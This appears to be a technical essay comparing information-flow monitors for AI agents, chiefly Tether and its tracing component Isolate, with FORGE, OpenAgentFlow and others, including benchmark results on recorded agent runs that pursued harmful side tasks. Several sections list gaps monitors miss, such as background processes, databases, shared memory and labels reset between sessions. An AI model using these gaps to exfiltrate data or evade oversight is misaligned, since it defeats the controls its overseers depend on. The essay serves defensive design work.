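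A monitor could keep a log of past events instead of labels. Sistla and colleagues wrote the same rule in Dogwood, an AWS policy language whose rules can refer to earlier events. One Dogwood rule catches a direct copy, but a copy through a temporary file needs another rule, and a chain of three copies needs one more. If *m* different actions can copy a file, covering every chain of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. Three actions and four copies need 120 patterns, which still miss a chain of five. A rule against uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory catches chains of any length, but it also blocks the harmless template. A rival's developers made this comparison, but the count follows from Dogwood's lack of recursion. A label avoids the problem because it summarises a file's whole history in one value.

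### How labels change

Each label in Tether's full policy has two parts: a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, from lowest to highest) and whether the data is trusted. The agent's context, the text the model works from, also has a label. In the table, ⊔ means taking the stricter value of each part.

| Event | New label |
|---|---|
| A command prints a file to the agent | context = context ⊔ file |
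| The agent writes its own text into a file | file = file ⊔ context |
| A command copies a file over another | target = source |
| A command joins several files into one | target = source 1 ⊔ source 2 ⊔ … |
| A command deletes a file | file = the least strict label |

The rules for copying and joining also take in a label on the target's directory, which the table leaves out.

Tether needs the context label because a model can paraphrase. If the agent prints the inventory and then writes a summary in its own words, no tool can reliably tell which sentences came from the inventory, so Tether treats the whole summary as Sensitive. A plain copy doesn't change the context label because it doesn't pass through the model. None of Tether's eleven kinds of action lowers the label. Under the full policy, an agent that has printed a Sensitive file therefore can't upload anything, even a public template,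 to outside sites for the rest of the session.

### What Tether owns and what it rebuilds

| State | Who holds the authoritative value | How Tether gets it |
|---|---|---|
| File labels | Tether | the user's path patterns at the start, then each inferred read, write or copy |
| Context label | Tether | the output that commands show the agent |
| Process tree | kernel | the calls that create processes or start programs |
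| Open descriptors and pipes | kernel | the calls that open, duplicate or redirect them |
| Privilege level | kernel | calls that change identity, and programs such as sudo |

By the earlier test, the labels are records rather than copies, since no other component could correct them. They still aren't reliable, because a label will be wrong if Tether misses a copy operation.

The process tree and file descriptors that Tether rebuilds are shadow state. Tether traces each command's system calls separately, so this state only has to last as long as the command. But if Tether lost track of a descriptor, as Janus did with dup2, it could attribute a write to the wrong file, and that file's label would stay wrong after the command ended.

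An error in the privilege level matters less because conditions in Tether's policy language can refer to labels and to lists of files or hosts, but not to the current privilege level. The policy instead blocks attempts to gain privileges once the context contains Sensitive or untrusted data.

### Run first, then commit

Tether's component for running commands is called Isolate. A command goes through it in five steps:

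1. Isolate places a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its writes go to a scratch directory.
2. The command runs under strace, a Linux tool that lists every system call a process makes. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Isolate turns the trace into abstract actions such as read, copy and upload.
4. The monitor checks each action against the labels and the policy.
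5. If the policy permits everything, Isolate writes the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it throws the layer away.

Isolate keeps a list of the files each process has read and passes the list through pipes to other processes. When a process writes a file, Isolate infers a plain write if the process has read nothing, a copy if it has read one file, and a join if it has read several. It treats printing to the screen as the agent reading every file on the list, and sending data to the network as uploading every file on it. Isolate emits a network action for both the numerical address and the host name, so a false name can't hide the real destination.

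Tether checks the files a command has already written and then commits those same files, much as Ostia bound the same socket it had examined. This order avoids much of the trouble that shell gateways have, because a gateway that reads a command before it runs has to predict whether a change of directory will succeed or which program "git" will start.

The scheme works less well for network requests, because a command usually needs the reply before it can continue. The proxy therefore allows or blocks each request based on the trace so far. If the command later does something forbidden, Isolate can discard the command's files but can't recall requests already sent. Those requests were permitted at the time, so nothing has leaked, but a remote server may be left with a partly completed operation.

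Discarding files also creates a small risk that the labels will be wrong. Suppose a command copies a public file over a sensitive one, which lowers the label, and then attempts something forbidden. Discarding the layer restores the sensitive contents, so the old label must be restored too. Sistla and colleagues prove that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged, but the proof covers one abstract action at a time, and a single command can produce several.

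### The price of assuming the worst

System calls show that a process read a.txt and later wrote b.txt, but not what it did with the data in memory. Isolate treats b.txt as containing data from a.txt, even if the two are unrelated. This is the rule of allowing a call only if every possible state permits it, applied to data flows.

The assumption is overly cautious for commands that read many files. An agent that searches a whole disk for a word opens every readable file, including any marked Secret. The agent may see only one harmless matching line, but the trace looks the same as if the program had used everything it opened. Sistla and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of working from system calls.

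Isolate makes exceptions for reads that carry no information about the agent's purpose. It ignores the system files that every program loads at startup, if they are unmodified, and treats standard system directories as a single unit. Without these exceptions, listing one directory could produce hundreds of actions.

### Proofs, random tests and recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For the 24-rule policy in their experiments, they proved seven properties that hold for action sequences of any length. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if the context starts without any. The proofs take the abstract actions as given, so they can't show that Isolate inferred the right ones.

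The developers therefore tested Isolate with a fuzzer, a program that generates random test cases. The fuzzer first plans a sequence of steps, for example that A goes into B and then B and C go into D, and derives the correct labels and decision from that plan. It then carries out each step by a method chosen at random from the many that Linux offers, such as ordinary copy commands, chains of pipes, kernel calls that move data directly between files, duplicated descriptors, links, and programs that do their own reading and writing. If Isolate's labels or decision differ from the planned ones, there is an error. The test is well designed, but it covers only the methods the developers listed. Separate adversarial testing also exposed gaps in the tracing, which the developers fixed.

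The main experiment replayed recorded runs of AI agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest contains system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena contains software work in environments with several services. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. The results below cover runs in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind Tether models.

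| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Benign runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Claude Code's auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Claude Code's auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto mode uses a language model to review commands. Tether did better on harmful runs partly because auto mode missed attacks inside scripts, whose behaviour isn't visible in the command line. But once auto mode had the same policy in writing, it stopped fewer benign runs than Tether.

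In 50 of the 74 false stops, the agent tried to edit a protected file, such as the system's list of users, that the task hadn't asked it to change. In seven, it tried to contact a host that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct under the policy, which seems fair, though they may block a package installation that the user wanted. The other 17 came from reads of Sensitive or Secret files, typically during broad searches, so Isolate's assumption about data flow causes false stops in about 1% of benign runs.

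The 4.7% rate of wrongly stopped harmless runs is probably optimistic for new work. The developers set each task's permissions from its description, without using the harmful side tasks, but they repeatedly refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped over-blocking, then reported results on the same benchmarks. Real attacks are also much rarer than in the experiment. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, Tether would wrongly stop about 47 runs for each attack it blocked.

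### Background processes and databases

This set of runs left out two common kinds of work, one of which is background processes. Isolate pauses a process that outlives its command, then resumes or ends it according to the verdict, but tracing stops when the foreground command finishes. A resumed process could therefore copy files without any label changing.

The other is database work, because a database server is a separate process that Isolate doesn't trace. An agent could store the inventory in a table with one command and read it back with another. Tether would observe only two connections to the server, and file labels can't track the rows in the table.

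A stricter version of the policy blocks commands that start background work, including service managers and scheduled jobs, as well as connections to database servers and operations on database files. Tether only has to detect these channels, not interpret what passes through them, much as RDS Proxy pins a connection after a change it can't track. The stricter policy also blocks shared memory and io_uring, a Linux interface through which programs can transfer data without the usual read and write calls.

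According to Sistla and colleagues, the stricter policy can intercept another 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest's runs and 71.5% of LinuxArena's. The LinuxArena figure suggests that much ordinary software work involves a service or a database. They don't report how many benign runs the stricter policy would stop, and an agent that can't use a database is of little use to many developers. A further 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest's runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena's need someone to judge content. For example, labels can't reveal that an agent has put malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit.

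### Engines that learn from calls and results

Tracing is slow and works only for programs on the monitor's own machine. Other policy engines build a history from the tool calls or from what the tools return.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assign each command a fixed rule in advance for labeling its result. A copy gets its source's label, a joined file is sensitive if any of its sources is, and a redacted file is sensitive only if the source was sensitive and the redaction failed. The monitor uses these rules to predict the next state in its intercept, evaluate and commit cycle.

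Their version works with probabilities. In their example, an agent redacts a.txt, joins the result with b.txt, makes a copy and sends it to a vendor. The probability is 0.9 that a.txt is sensitive, 0.2 that b.txt is sensitive, and 0.1 that redaction fails. The redacted part is therefore sensitive with a probability of at most 0.1. In the worst case, this adds to the 0.2 for b.txt, for a total of 0.3. Treating the three facts as independent gives 0.272, so a monitor that assumed independence and blocked at 0.3 would let the file go.

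FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records events instead of labelling files. Messages, tool calls and results are nodes in a graph, and an edge means that a later event may depend on an earlier one. FORGE treats each message from the model as dependent on every message the model has received. A rule can block an email if its chain of dependencies includes both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, adding FORGE to a prompting defence cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks that agents completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. That is a much bigger drawback than FORGE's delay, which was under a millisecond per decision in another test.

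A single label for the whole session is simpler still. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks up each resource in a catalogue when the agent accesses it. The session takes on the strictest classification so far, and neither that classification nor a ban on sending data out can be undone. Before each call, the monitor checks the session's label, the resource in the call, and a combined policy for all the session's tools. If it finds a conflict between a ban on sending data out and a tool that does so, it ends the session.

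*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks values. When a contacts tool returns a phone number, the monitor stores the number and its source, and can recognise it later in a calendar note or an email, even from a different agent. The monitor does not rely on an agent's own account of where a value came from. It records values only at points where the developers have installed code to observe them.

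### When a tool does something else

Tether doesn't use a tool's description, so a misleading description doesn't affect it as long as the tool runs locally. Under Solko-Breslin and colleagues' fixed rules, if a redaction program also saved a backup of the original, the backup would have no sensitive label. Their failure probability measures only how often redaction misses something, so it doesn't account for the backup. Developers estimate this probability from trials, with a margin for small samples. Even with no failures in 100 trials, its 95% upper limit is about 3%. The estimate also depends on an attacker being unable to influence how often the tool fails, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume.

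The tool catalogue in Schneider and colleagues' test lists the shell as an internal-only tool that handles Restricted data. Their checks refuse calls to tools declared outbound, so this rule doesn't block the shell, even though a shell can run a program that contacts any host it can reach. The internal-only declaration is true only if something else, such as a sandbox or the network, keeps the shell from connecting out.

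FORGE would record the shell call that copies the inventory, and the later upload would depend on it. But the copy returns no text, so nothing in the result marks it as sensitive. A policy author would have to write a rule that recognises the inventory's name in the command, and a script could make the same copy without mentioning that name. The paper states that its guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts about what happened.

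OpenAgentFlow matches values, so it can miss one that a tool has changed. In a test of 300 cases, it blocked 164 of the 172 actions it should have (95.35%) and wrongly blocked ten of the 128 harmless ones. Chen and colleagues trace the errors mainly to disguised sensitive values and to harmless numbers that resemble protected ones. When a value may have been disguised, Tether errs in the opposite direction, because it would assume that the value was still in the file.

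### When a call fails half-way

Suppose report.txt contains the inventory and the agent tries to copy a public template over it, but the copy fails because the disk is full or the file is locked. The monitor described by Solko-Breslin and colleagues commits the predicted state when it lets the call run. report.txt would then have the template's label while still containing the inventory, and the monitor would allow the next upload. A cautious implementation could avoid this wrongly modelled transition by keeping the stricter of the old and new labels until the tool reports success.

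Tether infers copies from actual writes, so a copy that never opened its target should change no label. It also handles partial writes. If a program changes part of a file without emptying it first, Isolate counts the old contents as one of the sources, so the result keeps the old label.

A label that can only rise is the safest kind of record when a call fails. If a read fails after Schneider and colleagues' monitor has raised the session's label, the session is restricted more than necessary, but nothing leaks. FORGE records a call and its result as separate events, so a rule can require a successful result, although a timeout still doesn't show whether the call succeeded.

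### When state changes unseen

A session's label is lost when the session ends, but the files the agent wrote remain. An agent governed by Schneider and colleagues' design could copy the inventory into the report on Monday. On Tuesday a new session starts at the lowest level, and the agent could upload the report, which is still listed as Public unless somebody has updated the catalogue. Tether would have the same gap if it reset labels from path patterns at the start of each session. FORGE would need an edge from Monday's copy to Tuesday's upload, and its developers warn that if an edge is missing, the policy cannot take that part of the history into account.

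Schneider and colleagues offer thin evidence for the part of their design that works during a session, only three illustrative scenarios. In one, an agent queries employee salaries and then attempts a cloud upload, which the monitor blocks. Their own rules for combining tools should have prevented any session with both the salary database and the upload tool, so the scenario doesn't show a case that only the running label would catch.

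People also change files. If a colleague pastes the inventory into the report in a text editor, there is no agent call and no command for Tether to trace. OpenAgentFlow explicitly excludes anything that bypasses its checkpoint, and in its trial on an Android emulator, two of 100 runs left no usable record. A monitor that keeps file labels could at least detect the colleague's edit by storing a fingerprint of each file's contents with its label. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the label describes an older version, and the monitor should treat the file as Sensitive until someone reviews it.
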